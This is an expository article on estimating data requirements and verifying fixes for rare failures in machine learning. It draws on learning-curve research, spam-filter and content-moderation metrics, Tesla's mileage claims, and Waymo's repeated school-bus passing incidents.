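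Measurement error adds to the uncertainty. If the team measured the 7% on 10,000 test examples, the true figure could easily be 6.5% or 7.5%. Even if the 10% is exact and there is no floor, the estimate is 1.8 million examples at 6.5% and 23 million at 7.5%. The formula raises the error to the power 1/α, so a 1% mistake in the predicted error changes the data estimate by about 4% when α is 0.26, and by about 10% when α is 0.1.

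### Four formulas and a correction

Mahmood and colleagues at NVIDIA measured the same problem on real image tasks. In one, a model needed 900,000 ImageNet images to reach 67% accuracy. They fitted four formulas to results from up to 600,000 images. Each formula predicted the accuracy at 900,000 images to within 1 to 6 percentage points, but the estimates of how many images the model needed to reach 67% were off by 120,000 to 310,000.

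The formulas all rise with n, the number of examples, and flatten as they go. Each has three adjustable numbers, θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃:

- Power law: θ₁·n^θ₂ + θ₃
- Arctangent: (200/π)·arctan(θ₁·(π/2)·n + θ₂) + θ₃
- Logarithm: θ₁·log(n + θ₂) + θ₃
- Algebraic root: 100n / (1 + |θ₁n|^θ₂)^(1/θ₂) + θ₃

In a harder test, the researchers started with only 10% of ImageNet and simulated a team that orders data, retrains, refits the curve and orders again if it has missed the target. They repeated this for many targets. The last three columns show the worst case, the smallest share of the needed data that the simulated team ended up with.

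| Formula | Typical error in predicted accuracy | One round | Five rounds | Five rounds, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 23.9 points | 43% | 85% | 107% |
| Arctangent | 3.2 points | 102% | 103% | 108% |
| Logarithm | 17.2 points | 47% | 90% | 106% |
| Algebraic root | 60.1 points | 33% | 94% | 103% |

The formula that best predicts accuracy isn't necessarily the best one for estimating how much data to collect. The arctangent appears to predict accuracy best by a clear margin, but it often greatly overestimates the data needed. For the 67% target, its estimate was about 4.5 million pictures, five times the requirement. A curve that levels off near the target can stay close to the true accuracy everywhere and still reach the target at far too large a dataset size.

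The other three formulas tend to underestimate how much data is needed, so Mahmood and colleagues proposed aiming for a slightly higher accuracy than required. They chose the margin by running the simulation on CIFAR-10, whose learning curve they already knew, and raising the target until the simulated team always collected enough. They then used the same margin on other tasks. With five rounds of collection, the simulated team collected between 1.03 and 2.5 times the minimum using the three corrected formulas.

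The correction is risky when there is only one round of data collection. In a task mapping the area around a car, the power law alone gave estimates as low as 58% of the required data, and the corrected version gave estimates at least 24 times too high. For a last round, Mahmood and colleagues suggest running several formulas and treating the lowest and highest estimates as a range. In their 3D object detection tests, the range contained the true requirement 88% of the time when the pilot was a tenth of the data. But on average it ran from about half the requirement to 31 times it, which is too wide to be much use for budgeting.

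These simulations were also easier than many real cases. The pilot was always at least a tenth of the full dataset, so the simulated team extrapolated to at most ten times the pilot's size. In the worked example above, even the most optimistic estimate of the data needed is 130 times the size of the larger pilot run. The simulated team also kept the same model and mix of data, while real teams change both.

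### Ordering under a budget and a deadline

The same group put a price on each kind of mistake in *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues, 2022). Their example is a startup that has five years to build an object detector. Each image costs $1, the startup can order once a year, and it loses $1 million in profit if it misses the target. It wants to minimise

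c·(q_T − q_0) + P·(1 if the model misses the target, otherwise 0)

Here c is the cost of an example, q_0 and q_T are the amounts of data at the start and the end, T is the number of rounds, and P is the penalty.

Learn-Optimize-Collect (LOC) resamples the pilot results many times and fits a curve to each sample, which gives a spread of estimates instead of a single number. With one round left, the best amount to order is the point where one more example raises the chance of reaching the target by c/P, the cost of an example divided by the penalty for missing the target. For the startup, another 10,000 images are worth buying only if they raise that chance by at least one percentage point.

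The table compares LOC with extending a single power-law curve. The last column is an average over the runs in which LOC met the target.

| Task | Rounds | Missed target, single curve | Missed target, LOC | Data LOC bought beyond the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet pictures | 1 | 99% | 37% | 49% |
| ImageNet pictures | 5 | 56% | 2% | 10% |
| Labelling street scenes | 1 | 77% | 12% | 203% |
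| Labelling street scenes | 5 | 23% | 0% | 35% |

Collecting the amount of data that a single fitted curve predicted missed the target most of the time, because it left no margin if the curve was too optimistic. In these tests, the researchers set the penalty for missing the target at the cost of 10 million images or more, so buying too much data cost little by comparison.

Rare classes make the problem harder. Mahmood and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into two halves and made images in one half 20 times as expensive as those in the other, to imitate hard-to-find classes. With one round, LOC missed the target 40% of the time, compared with 62% for the single curve. When it met the target, it spent about 43 times the minimum on average, even after the researchers removed the most extreme runs. With five rounds, it missed 24% of the time and spent about six times the minimum.

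### Starting from a few examples

A team may have only a handful of examples of a rare failure for its pilot. Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements*, studied pilots of about five images per class, using pretrained models. A power law without a floor is a straight line on logarithmic axes, but they found that the real curves bend at first and straighten later, and that error falls slowly in the early part. Extending a straight line from the early part therefore greatly overstates how much data a team needs.

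Their piecewise power law fits the first part of the learning curve with a quadratic and the rest with a straight line. A few pilot results aren't enough to locate the switch between them, so a second model predicts that point from the learning curves of other datasets. On 16 classification tasks, this cut the average error in predicted accuracy from 9.2 points to 5.8.

The second part of the method limits how much data the team collects in each round. The team stops when the uncertainty in the predicted accuracy reaches five percentage points, then retrains the model and refits the curve. In one example, using the plain power law led to collecting 12 times as much data as needed, compared with 1.9 times for the piecewise version and 1.2 times for the piecewise version with the limit.

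The limit seems to matter more than the new formula. On a set of aircraft photographs, the plain power law led to collecting about 40 times as much data as needed. The piecewise version led to collecting about 70 times as much as needed without the limit and about twice as much with it. On three of the classification tasks, the plain power law's estimate was more than 1,000 times too high. Extra rounds can't correct such an overestimate, because the team has already bought the data.

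The second part of the piecewise law is a straight line that falls forever, so the law has no floor. Jain and colleagues saw no floors in their datasets, but pilots the size of their largest ones would not have been large enough to show a floor in the worked example.

### Newer ways to estimate

More recent methods give a range instead of a single curve, or avoid the pilot curve. In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on many made-up learning curves. Some fell smoothly, some changed slope suddenly, and some rose before falling again. Given a few real results, the network returns a range of likely continuations. The researchers point out that a flat pilot curve may mean that the model has stopped improving or that it is about to improve sharply.

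Their range does not account for a curve that is already falling and later changes slope. The researchers considered such changes too hard to predict, so they never trained the network to expect them. These changes do happen. *Neural Scaling Laws for Learning-based Identification of Nonlinear Systems* (2025), which studied models of physical systems such as motors, found a case in which experiments with fewer than 10,000 data points could not predict performance with more. It concluded that extrapolation has a good chance of being accurate but offers "no guarantee".

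Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, use only 32 labelled examples to predict how quickly accuracy on a task will rise with more training data. They pick examples that a language model is unsure about and calculate how training on each one alone would change the model's parameters. If the changes point in similar directions, learning one example helps with the others, and the task should need less data. Across 30 tasks, the predictions had an average error of 8.6%. The method assumes that improvement ends by 5,000 examples, which held for most of the tasks. This assumption suits a team teaching a model a new skill, but not one trying to remove the last failures from a mature system.

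The evidence on extrapolation in other fields is mixed. *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) found that, for chest X-rays, the slope of the curve at 50 examples predicted well where performance would level off. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026), a review, found that the accuracy of extrapolation varied, with better results when researchers added similar data from elsewhere to the pilot.

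### Testing for a rare failure

A team needs enough test data to tell whether it has reached its target error rate. Suppose each trial fails independently with probability p. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance drops to 5% when np is about 3. So if a system passes n trials without a failure, the team can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A single failure in those trials raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

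*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing that a self-driving car is at least that safe would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

That is the best case, because it assumes nobody dies. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take about 11 billion miles. More frequent events take far fewer miles to check. For reported injuries, which occur 77 times per 100 million miles, the failure-free distance is 3.9 million miles.

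Checking the fix for a rare failure can take as much driving as collecting the data for it. Suppose a failure happens once per million miles, and the engineers need 30 real examples to fix it. Collecting them takes about 30 million miles. Showing that the car now fails less than once per 10 million miles takes another 30 million miles without a failure. Strictly, any later retraining restarts the count, because it can cause regressions.

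Testing only on the relevant scenes still requires enough driving to find them. If a scene occurs once per million miles, gathering 300 real cases takes about 300 million miles. Passing all 300 shows that the car fails in fewer than 1% of them, or less than once per 100 million miles. Ordinary driving would need the same 300 million miles to show that. However, a team can reuse the stored scenes to test every new version. If the engineers keep repairing the model until it passes these scenes, the test becomes too easy, and the 3/n rule no longer applies.

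The 3/n rule also leaves out everything the engineers know apart from the mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one researcher objects that developers always take precautions that justify some confidence in a car before it drives. The researcher's group calculated how much driving adds to that confidence. They still found strong claims hard to prove, and the result depended heavily on how much confidence the developers could justify beforehand.

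### Tesla's 10 billion miles

The best-known public estimate of a data requirement comes from Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. Musk first indicated that 6 billion miles would be enough for cars to drive without human supervision, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026). In January 2026, he raised the figure to roughly 10 billion, saying that reality has a "super long tail of complexity". He was responding to a post about NVIDIA's self-driving plans, and Tesla's fleet had driven almost 7.3 billion miles at the time, according to CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?*

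Around the start of May, Tesla's fleet passed 10 billion miles driven with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers the car while a driver watches the road. About 3.7 billion of those miles were in cities, according to Carscoops' *Musk Said 10 Billion Miles Would Crack ‘Safe Unsupervised’ FSD*, and the fleet was adding around 29 million a day. At that pace, it would have reached about 16 billion by December.

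Customers' Teslas still needed supervision in December. In October, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, had moved the date for unsupervised driving to the second quarter of 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*). Even then, owners would have to add their cars to Tesla's taxi fleet, which operated in parts of six metropolitan areas. On 3 December, Musk told shareholders he was 99% confident that unsupervised driving would work "everywhere on Earth next year" (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*).

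Tesla does not appear to have published a method for either mileage figure. None of these reports mentions a learning curve, a target failure rate or a rule for which miles count. CleanTechnica asked whether the total included years of driving with much weaker software, and whether the total would be the same for a car with different sensors. Tesla also saves only selected clips, so not every mile driven becomes training data.

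If failures followed a typical power law, going from 6 to 10 billion miles would cut the failure rate by only about 12% with an α of 0.25, or about 23% with an α of 0.5. That would not make a system safe if it was far from safe at 6 billion miles. Waymo had driverless cars in ten cities by May 2026, after 127 million autonomous miles, so a company's total mileage is a poor predictor of when its cars can drive alone.

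The 10 billion miles are no better as a safety test, because a driver was ready to step in throughout. The relevant distance is the much shorter one that cars have driven unsupervised. In July 2026, Tesla reported more than 380,000 such miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). By the 3/n rule, that record is consistent with a notable incident every 127,000 miles. Tesla's own figure for American drivers is one major collision every 660,000 miles, and showing with 95% confidence that the taxis match it would take about 2 million miles without one. By October, the taxis had driven nearly that far. If they had no major collisions, that would be roughly enough to show that they match the average driver on major collisions, but it is less than 1% of the distance needed for deaths.

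## Spam and abuse filtering as a long-running repair loop

A self-driving company may have to drive millions of miles before a rare failure recurs, while email providers hardly wait at all. Each time a user clicks "report spam" or moves a wanted message out of the spam folder, the provider receives a correctly labeled failure. Engineers have retrained spam filters on these reports for more than twenty years, so email offers one of the longest records of fixing errors by collecting data. Unlike driving, spam filtering faces opponents who notice which messages get through and change the rest.

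### From counting words to Gmail

Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, trained a filter to estimate from a message's contents how likely it was to be junk. Paul Graham's essay *A Plan for Spam* (2002) made the idea popular with a filter that learned from one person's own mail. Filters of this kind start with the odds that any message is spam, then multiply them by a ratio for each word:

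odds of spam = starting odds × (frequency of word 1 in spam ÷ its frequency in wanted mail) × (the same for word 2) × ...

Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the starting odds are 1 to 1. If "refinance" is 30 times as common in spam and "Tuesday" is three times as common in wanted mail, the odds that a message containing both is spam are 30 ÷ 3, or 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. The formula wrongly assumes that words occur independently, but updating it takes little computation. Each report changes the word counts, so a new sales phrase raises a message's spam odds soon after users report it.

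Gmail now combines several kinds of spam filter. The slide deck *Lessons learned while protecting Gmail* divides its 99.9% accuracy on spam among them. A large linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each feature of the message, accounts for 91.7 percentage points, hand-written rules for another 4.7 and deep learning for the last 3.5. Deep learning removed about 97% of the errors that the other two left. Each filter's share depends on the order in which the engineers added them, since deep learning alone would probably catch much of what the linear classifier does.

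### Gmail's 99.9%

Google announced in Somanchi's *The mail you want, not the spam you don't* (2015) that it was using neural networks against spam. At the time, less than 0.1% of the email in an average inbox was spam, and the filter treated 0.05% of wanted mail as spam, according to TechRadar's *Google is building the ultimate spam-killing AI*. Google later said that Gmail blocked spam and phishing with over 99.9% accuracy, and that 50% to 70% of the messages it received were spam (ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning*). In September 2025, Google again gave a figure of over 99.9%, for phishing and malware (Android Authority, 2025). Its current safety page, *Email that keeps your private information safe*, applies that figure to spam, phishing and malware together.

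The 2015 figure is the share of the inbox that is spam, while the later ones are shares of the bad mail that Gmail stops. If half of incoming mail is spam and the filter stops 99.9% of it, about 0.1% of the inbox is spam. If 70% of incoming mail is spam, the same filter lets through enough to make up about 0.23% of the inbox.

The number also can't show a trend, because filters that stop 99.91% and 99.99% of spam both stop "more than 99.9%", even though the first lets through nine times as much. Google has meanwhile reported improvements. In 2019, new filters built with its TensorFlow software blocked an extra 100 million spam messages a day, according to The Verge's *Gmail is now blocking 100 million extra spam messages every day*. In December 2024, a new language model blocked 20% more spam than before, according to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*.

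These gains are hard to reconcile with a steady 99.9% block rate. Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam messages a minute, or about 14 billion a day, so a miss rate of 0.1% would let through only about 14 million a day, too few for the new filters to catch another 100 million. Either Gmail was missing more than 0.1% of spam in 2019, or the new filters caught mail that the older figure had not counted as spam.

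### Virus Bulletin's tests

The security publication Virus Bulletin has run its VBSpam tests since before 2010. Testers send the same live stream of email to competing products and count the spam each one misses and the wanted messages it blocks. Virus Bulletin's *Kaspersky Linux Mail Security VBSpam Test Results Summary* covers ten tests of that product from March 2013 to September 2014. The product caught 99.39% of spam in the first test and between 99.75% and 99.92% in the other nine.

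Răileanu and Luca (2026) report in *VBSpam email security comparative review* that eight of the ten full products in the May 2026 test caught between 99.898% and 99.988% of spam and blocked no wanted mail. The best product missed about 12 of nearly 98,000 spam messages. The median product missed about 0.04%, roughly a quarter of what the Kaspersky product typically missed twelve years earlier. The comparison is rough because it sets one product against ten others on different spam.

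Performance fell as well as rose between those dates. *VBSpam comparative review November 2014* (Grooten, 2014) found it mostly poorer than in recent tests, and it took until September 2015 for every full product to earn certification again (Grooten, 2015, *VBSpam comparative review September 2015*). *VBSpam Email Security Comparative Review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2021) attributed the difficulties in 2021 to non-English phishing and short-lived malware campaigns.

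The tests measure missed spam much more precisely than blocked mail. The May 2026 test included only 1,177 wanted messages, not counting newsletters. By the 3/n rule, a product that blocked none of them could still block up to 0.25% of wanted mail, five times the rate that Google reported for Gmail in 2015.

### Rule-breaking views on YouTube and Facebook

Video and social media companies publish figures that are easier to follow over time. YouTube's violative view rate is the share of video views that go to videos that break its rules, excluding spam. YouTube estimates it by sampling views and sending the videos to reviewers. Meta, which owns Facebook, measures the prevalence of hate speech in much the same way, by having reviewers label a sample of the content that people saw (Kantor, 2020, *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech*).

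The table gives both rates per 10,000 views. The YouTube figures come from Google's *Transparency Report*, and the Facebook figures begin in 2020, when Meta first published them.

| Year | YouTube, rule-breaking videos, October to December | Facebook, hate speech, July to September |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 63–72 | |
| 2018 | 23–27 | |
| 2019 | 16–18 | |
| 2020 | 16–18 | 10–11 |
| 2021 | 12–14 | 3 |
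| 2022 | 9–11 | about 2 |
| 2023 | 11–12 | about 2 |
| 2024 | 8–9 | |

YouTube's rate first fell below half its starting value after two quarters, then reached about a quarter of that value after seven quarters and about an eighth after 28. The total time roughly quadrupled with each halving, as it would under a power law with an exponent of 0.5 if useful data accumulated steadily. A floor near 10 views per 10,000 fits the later years about as well, since the quarterly rate stayed between 8 and 14 from mid-2021 to the end of 2024.

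Neither curve explains the largest drop in the rate, from 19–21 in the second quarter of 2021 to 9–11 in the third, after almost two years with little change. Adding examples steadily would not normally halve an error rate in three months. Google occasionally revises its sampling method and reports each quarter by the method then in use, so part of the drop could come from a change in measurement.

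Google also warns that the rate will rise whenever it bans something new. Its log of reporting changes, *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, attributes a slight increase in early 2025 to stricter rules on online gambling. When YouTube introduced the metric, it linked the rate's decline of more than 70% since 2017 to its investment in people and machine learning (YouTube, 2021).

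Hate speech on Facebook fell faster and then levelled off. It made up 5 to 6 of every 10,000 views in early 2021 (Glenday, 2021, *Hate speech comprises 6 of every 10,000 Facebook views despite improvement*) and 3 by the third quarter. It stayed at about 2 from early 2022 to late 2023, according to Meta data in Statista's *Prevalence of hate speech violations on Facebook worldwide*.

In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021* (Rosen, 2021), Meta credited the fall in prevalence to both better detection and changes in how it ranks posts in people's feeds. If the feed shows a hateful post to 100 people instead of 10,000, prevalence falls even if the classifier is no better at recognising the post.

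The flat stretch is also partly due to the limits of measurement. A rate that Meta rounds to 2 in 10,000 could have fallen from 2.4 to 1.6, a drop of a third, without changing the published figure. To measure that rate to within about 10%, reviewers would need to label some 500,000 views, enough to find around 100 cases. As with any rare class, reviewers' labelling errors can make up much of such a low rate.

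Other published numbers are less useful for judging progress. Meta's proactive rate, the share of removed hate speech that its systems found before a user reported it, rose from 23.6% in late 2017 to over 97% in 2021. Rosen points out in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) that this rate doesn't count what the systems missed. The number of removals is also ambiguous. It fell from 13.5 million to 10.6 million in the third quarter of 2022, and Meta's *Integrity and Transparency Reports, Third Quarter 2022* (2022) attributes the fall to more accurate AI that made fewer mistaken removals.

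### Meta's new rules in 2025

In January 2025, Meta renamed its hate speech rules "hateful conduct" and permitted some statements that it had previously removed, such as allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation (Schneider, 2025, *Meta removes many hate speech protections*). It also focused its automated systems on illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism and fraud, and waited for user reports before acting on less severe ones (Fortune, 2025).

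Prevalence includes only content that breaks the current rules, so after the change the published figure could stay level while people saw more of the posts that Meta would have counted in 2024. Meta told reporters that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025" (The Star's *Watchdog*, 2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments had risen from 6,900 to more than 30,000 (Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*). These statements can both be true because the group used its own definition and counted comments, not the share of all views, and Meta had also begun showing people more political content.

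Meta has changed its measuring methods too. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes a mid-2025 rise in reported nudity on Instagram to better measurement, not to people seeing more of it. In March 2026, in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, the company announced that AI tools would help measure prevalence from its next report onward. That report, the *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), describes prevalence as steady in most areas, but its summary gives no figure for hate speech. The Facebook series from 2020 to 2023 therefore has no comparable continuation.

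### Where to set the threshold

A filter produces a probability, and someone has to decide how high it must be before the filter blocks a message. If blocking a wanted message does as much harm as letting through c spam messages, the filter should block a message only when the probability of spam is above

c / (1 + c)

The threshold is 83% if c is 5 and 99% if c is 100. The message with "refinance" and "Tuesday" had a spam probability of about 91%, so the filter would block it at the first threshold and deliver it at the second.

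Suppose a provider receives 1,100 messages like that one, of which 1,000 are spam and 100 are wanted. Delivering them all means missing 1,000 spam messages. Blocking them all is as harmful as missing 500 spam messages if c is 5, or 10,000 if c is 100. A provider that considers lost mail very harmful will let all 1,000 spam messages through, even though its filter has correctly estimated the probability that each message is spam. More examples of the same kind won't reduce these errors unless they help the filter distinguish the wanted messages from the spam.

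Virus Bulletin ranks the products it tests by the percentage of spam caught minus five times the percentage of wanted mail blocked. The May 2026 test had about 98,000 spam messages and fewer than 1,200 wanted ones, so blocking a single wanted message lowered a product's score as much as missing about 410 spam messages. Virus Bulletin's top award also requires a product to block no wanted mail, so vendors have good reason to set a high threshold for blocking and let a few spam messages through.

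Rosen gives the same reason for Facebook's high threshold for automatic removal. With a lower threshold, the system would take down more posts by people describing or condemning hate speech they had received. Posts below the threshold may still get less distribution or go to a human reviewer.

In 2025 Meta raised its threshold for removing content to make fewer mistakes, and by August it had cut mistaken removals by more than 75% in the United States. In the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook increased, which Meta attributed to its changes to reduce mistakes. Later that year, Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. So about one removal in ten was still a mistake, and lowering the threshold to catch more violations would cause more mistakes.

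### When the sender answers each repair

Spammers usually change their messages when a filter blocks them. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this as a game in which the spammer looks for the easiest disguise that gets past the filter, and the filter's designer chooses the best response.

Suppose a filter adds up points and blocks any message with 6 or more. An advertisement scores 9, with 4 points for "pills", 3 for "discount" and 2 for a link to an unknown site. The words "meeting" and "invoice" each subtract 2 points because they are common in wanted mail. The spammer earns $10 for each batch that arrives, but each way of disguising the advertisement takes effort or loses sales. After each disguise, the engineers retrain the filter on users' reports.

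| Disguise | Score at first | Cost | Profit | What retraining changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add "meeting" and "invoice" | 5 | $1 | $9 | The two words no longer subtract points |
| Write "p1lls" | 5 | $3 | $7 | "p1lls" scores 4 points |
| Put the offer in a picture | 2 | $6 | $4 | The filter reads text in pictures |
| Break into a company's email account | 2 | $12 | −$2 | Nothing, because the spammer gives up |

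The filter gets better in every round, but the advertisement keeps arriving until the fourth, so a chart of the spam that got through would look flat for most of the game. The repairs reduce the spammer's profit, and users benefit only when that profit reaches zero. A spammer who could automate the break-in for $5 would start again.

Each repair can also make the filter block wanted mail. A pharmacist's message containing "pills", "meeting" and a link scored 4 before the first retraining and 6 afterwards, so the filter now blocks it.

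Dalvi and colleagues showed how a designer could predict how a spammer will disguise messages and adjust the filter first. Their analysis assumes that each side knows the other's costs and methods. A real provider has to guess how much a disguise costs the spammer, and if it prepares for disguises that nobody uses, it blocks wanted mail for no benefit.

Responding quickly can matter more than having more data. If spammers change their disguise every ten days, and the provider takes one day to collect reports and retrain, spam gets through on one day in ten. That fraction is the same for the hundredth disguise as for the first, even though the provider has a hundred times as many examples by then. Cutting the response time to half a day would halve the spam that gets through. The slides on Gmail's defences accordingly advise engineers to plan for attacks that come in bursts.

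### How quickly a frozen filter goes out of date

A filter makes more errors as spam and malware change if engineers stop updating it. According to a Google security whitepaper, 63% of the malicious documents that Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next. A filter that recognised only yesterday's documents would miss about 63% of today's. A trained model should last longer, because new documents often share features with old ones, but it also goes out of date.

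Researchers long underestimated this problem in malware detection. Published detectors for Android malware had F1 scores of up to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of malicious apps that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argue in *TESSERACT* that two testing mistakes commonly inflate these scores.

If researchers ignore dates and split their apps into training and test sets at random, the detector trains on some apps that are newer than some of the apps it is tested on. In use, it would have to recognise new malware from older examples.

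The other is to test on an unrealistic mix of apps. Suppose a detector catches 95% of malicious apps and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If half of the test apps are malicious, its F1 is about 0.97. If only one app in 100 is malicious, more than half of the same detector's alarms are false and its F1 is about 0.65.

In an extended version of the work, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) again link the decline in detectors' performance to changes in operating systems and attacks. The speed of the decline is harder to estimate. In *Breaking Out from the Tesseract*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on two widely used collections of Android apps from the same period and got very different results. A company therefore can't assume that its own filter will decay at a published rate. It can measure its own rate by running an old version on current mail without letting it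 block anything, much as Tesla runs new networks in shadow mode.

### Gains that did not come from more examples

Some of the largest improvements came from changes other than adding more examples to the same model. Gmail, for example, bans executable attachments, which are programs that run when the recipient opens them. The ban stops every such program, including ones nobody has seen before, and spammers can't get around it by rewording a message. It also prevents Gmail users from sending each other programs this way.

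According to ITPro, Google also uses a dedicated model to briefly hold back fewer than 0.05% of messages while Gmail runs a more rigorous phishing analysis. The extra computing goes to a few doubtful messages, and the delay allows time for warnings about a new attack to arrive.

A new model can help even when the examples stay the same. A filter with a fixed list of known words gets no signal from "p1lls" until users report it. Google developed RETVec, a way of turning text into numbers, and put it into Gmail's spam classifier. RETVec works from the characters, so a misspelled word stays close to the original. This repair covers many disguises at once, which makes disguising words much less profitable for spammers.

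Language models are a larger change of the same sort. In 2024, Google introduced one that it had trained on phishing, malware and spam. The model reviews 1,000 times as many user reports a day as Google reviewed before. After a year of such changes, Gmail users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the holiday season than a year earlier, though some of the drop may have come from scammers sending fewer messages.

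Meta credits language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 10–11 views per 10,000 in late 2025 to 7–8 in mid-2026. That is a fall of nearly 30% in six months, in a category Meta had policed for years. If the figures are right, the earlier level was not the lowest Meta could reach. But Meta had planned to start measuring prevalence with AI tools in the same report, so the new method may account for some of the fall.

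Sender authentication works without reading the message. SPF lets a domain, such as a company's web address, list the servers that may send its mail. DKIM adds a cryptographic signature, and DMARC lets the domain specify what the receiving provider should do when these checks fail. Since February 2024, anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts has had to use authentication, according to Expanded Ramblings' *Gmail Statistics (2026)* (2026). A message forged to look like it came from a bank now fails authentication, however convincing its wording is.

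Attackers can still send mail from accounts that pass the checks. Răileanu and Luca describe a phishing message in the May 2026 test that came through Jira, a system for tracking support requests. The attacker typed a false warning about a suspended web address into a support ticket, and Jira sent it out as a genuine notification with a valid signature. Another message, probably sent from a hijacked business account, passed all three checks. Its text was a plain request to process a purchase order, and the harmful link was in an attached Word document. Microsoft's filter rated the message unlikely to be spam.

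## Recurring failures of self-driving cars on the road

In 2025 and 2026, two kinds of failure at Waymo continued after repairs, while the company was reporting far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have. Unlike spammers trying to get past a filter, road crews and school-bus drivers don't change their behaviour to get past a self-driving car, so a repaired failure should stay repaired unless the software or the roads change.

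### Stopped school buses

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm while children get on or off, and other drivers generally have to wait until they finish. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week. Given that mileage, NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

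In its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that its cars already had a feature that stopped them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and moved off to clear the path. The older feature had not caused this behaviour before the release, so the failure was a regression caused by changing a different part of the system.

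Engineers identified the cause in October and sent a fix to the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. The fleet drove two million miles a week, so it received about one citation every 1.2 million miles.

By early December, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 illegal school-bus passings by Waymo cars. Violations continued after Waymo's updates, with five in November and one on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*. The district wrote that the updates were "clearly not working as intended" (TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*). Some of the cars in the November incidents may not have had the fix yet, but the 1 December incident came two weeks after the last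 car received it. Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had fixed the problem and whether it would stop driving at the times the district had requested.

Waymo filed a recall on 10 December 2025. For software, a recall is a formal report of a safety defect and its remedy, and Waymo's cars had already received the update. More incidents followed in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, and the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining them.

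On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier remedy had worked. The regulator had identified "a large number of reported incidents" involving school buses, and "a majority" of them happened after 17 November 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post that quotes the filing. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

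### How much the fix achieved

NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents, but the Austin figures give a rough minimum. Thirteen of the 19 Austin incidents came before the updates. If NHTSA counted all 13, the majority that came after the updates must number at least 14.

That could still be a large improvement. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and roughly 36 school weeks passed between then and the opening of the query. If the fix had done nothing, the later period would have produced about four times as many incidents as the earlier one. If only slightly more than half of the incidents came in the later period, the fix cut the weekly number by about three quarters, and the number per mile by even more, because Waymo's fleet also grew during the year. If an overwhelming majority came in the later period, the fix achieved little.

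The comparison also assumes that people reported incidents equally well throughout. By 2026, school districts, journalists and two federal agencies were looking for Waymos near school buses, so they probably caught a larger share of incidents. Waymo's statement that it went eight months without citations could instead miss incidents, since its own filing describes one in September 2025 that led to no citation. The statement is still encouraging, because those eight months include several months of term time under close scrutiny.

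The query does not mean that the fix failed. NHTSA will look for the cause of the later incidents, which may differ from the one Waymo repaired. For example, a car could pass a bus because it doesn't detect the stop arm, and the November update might not have addressed that.

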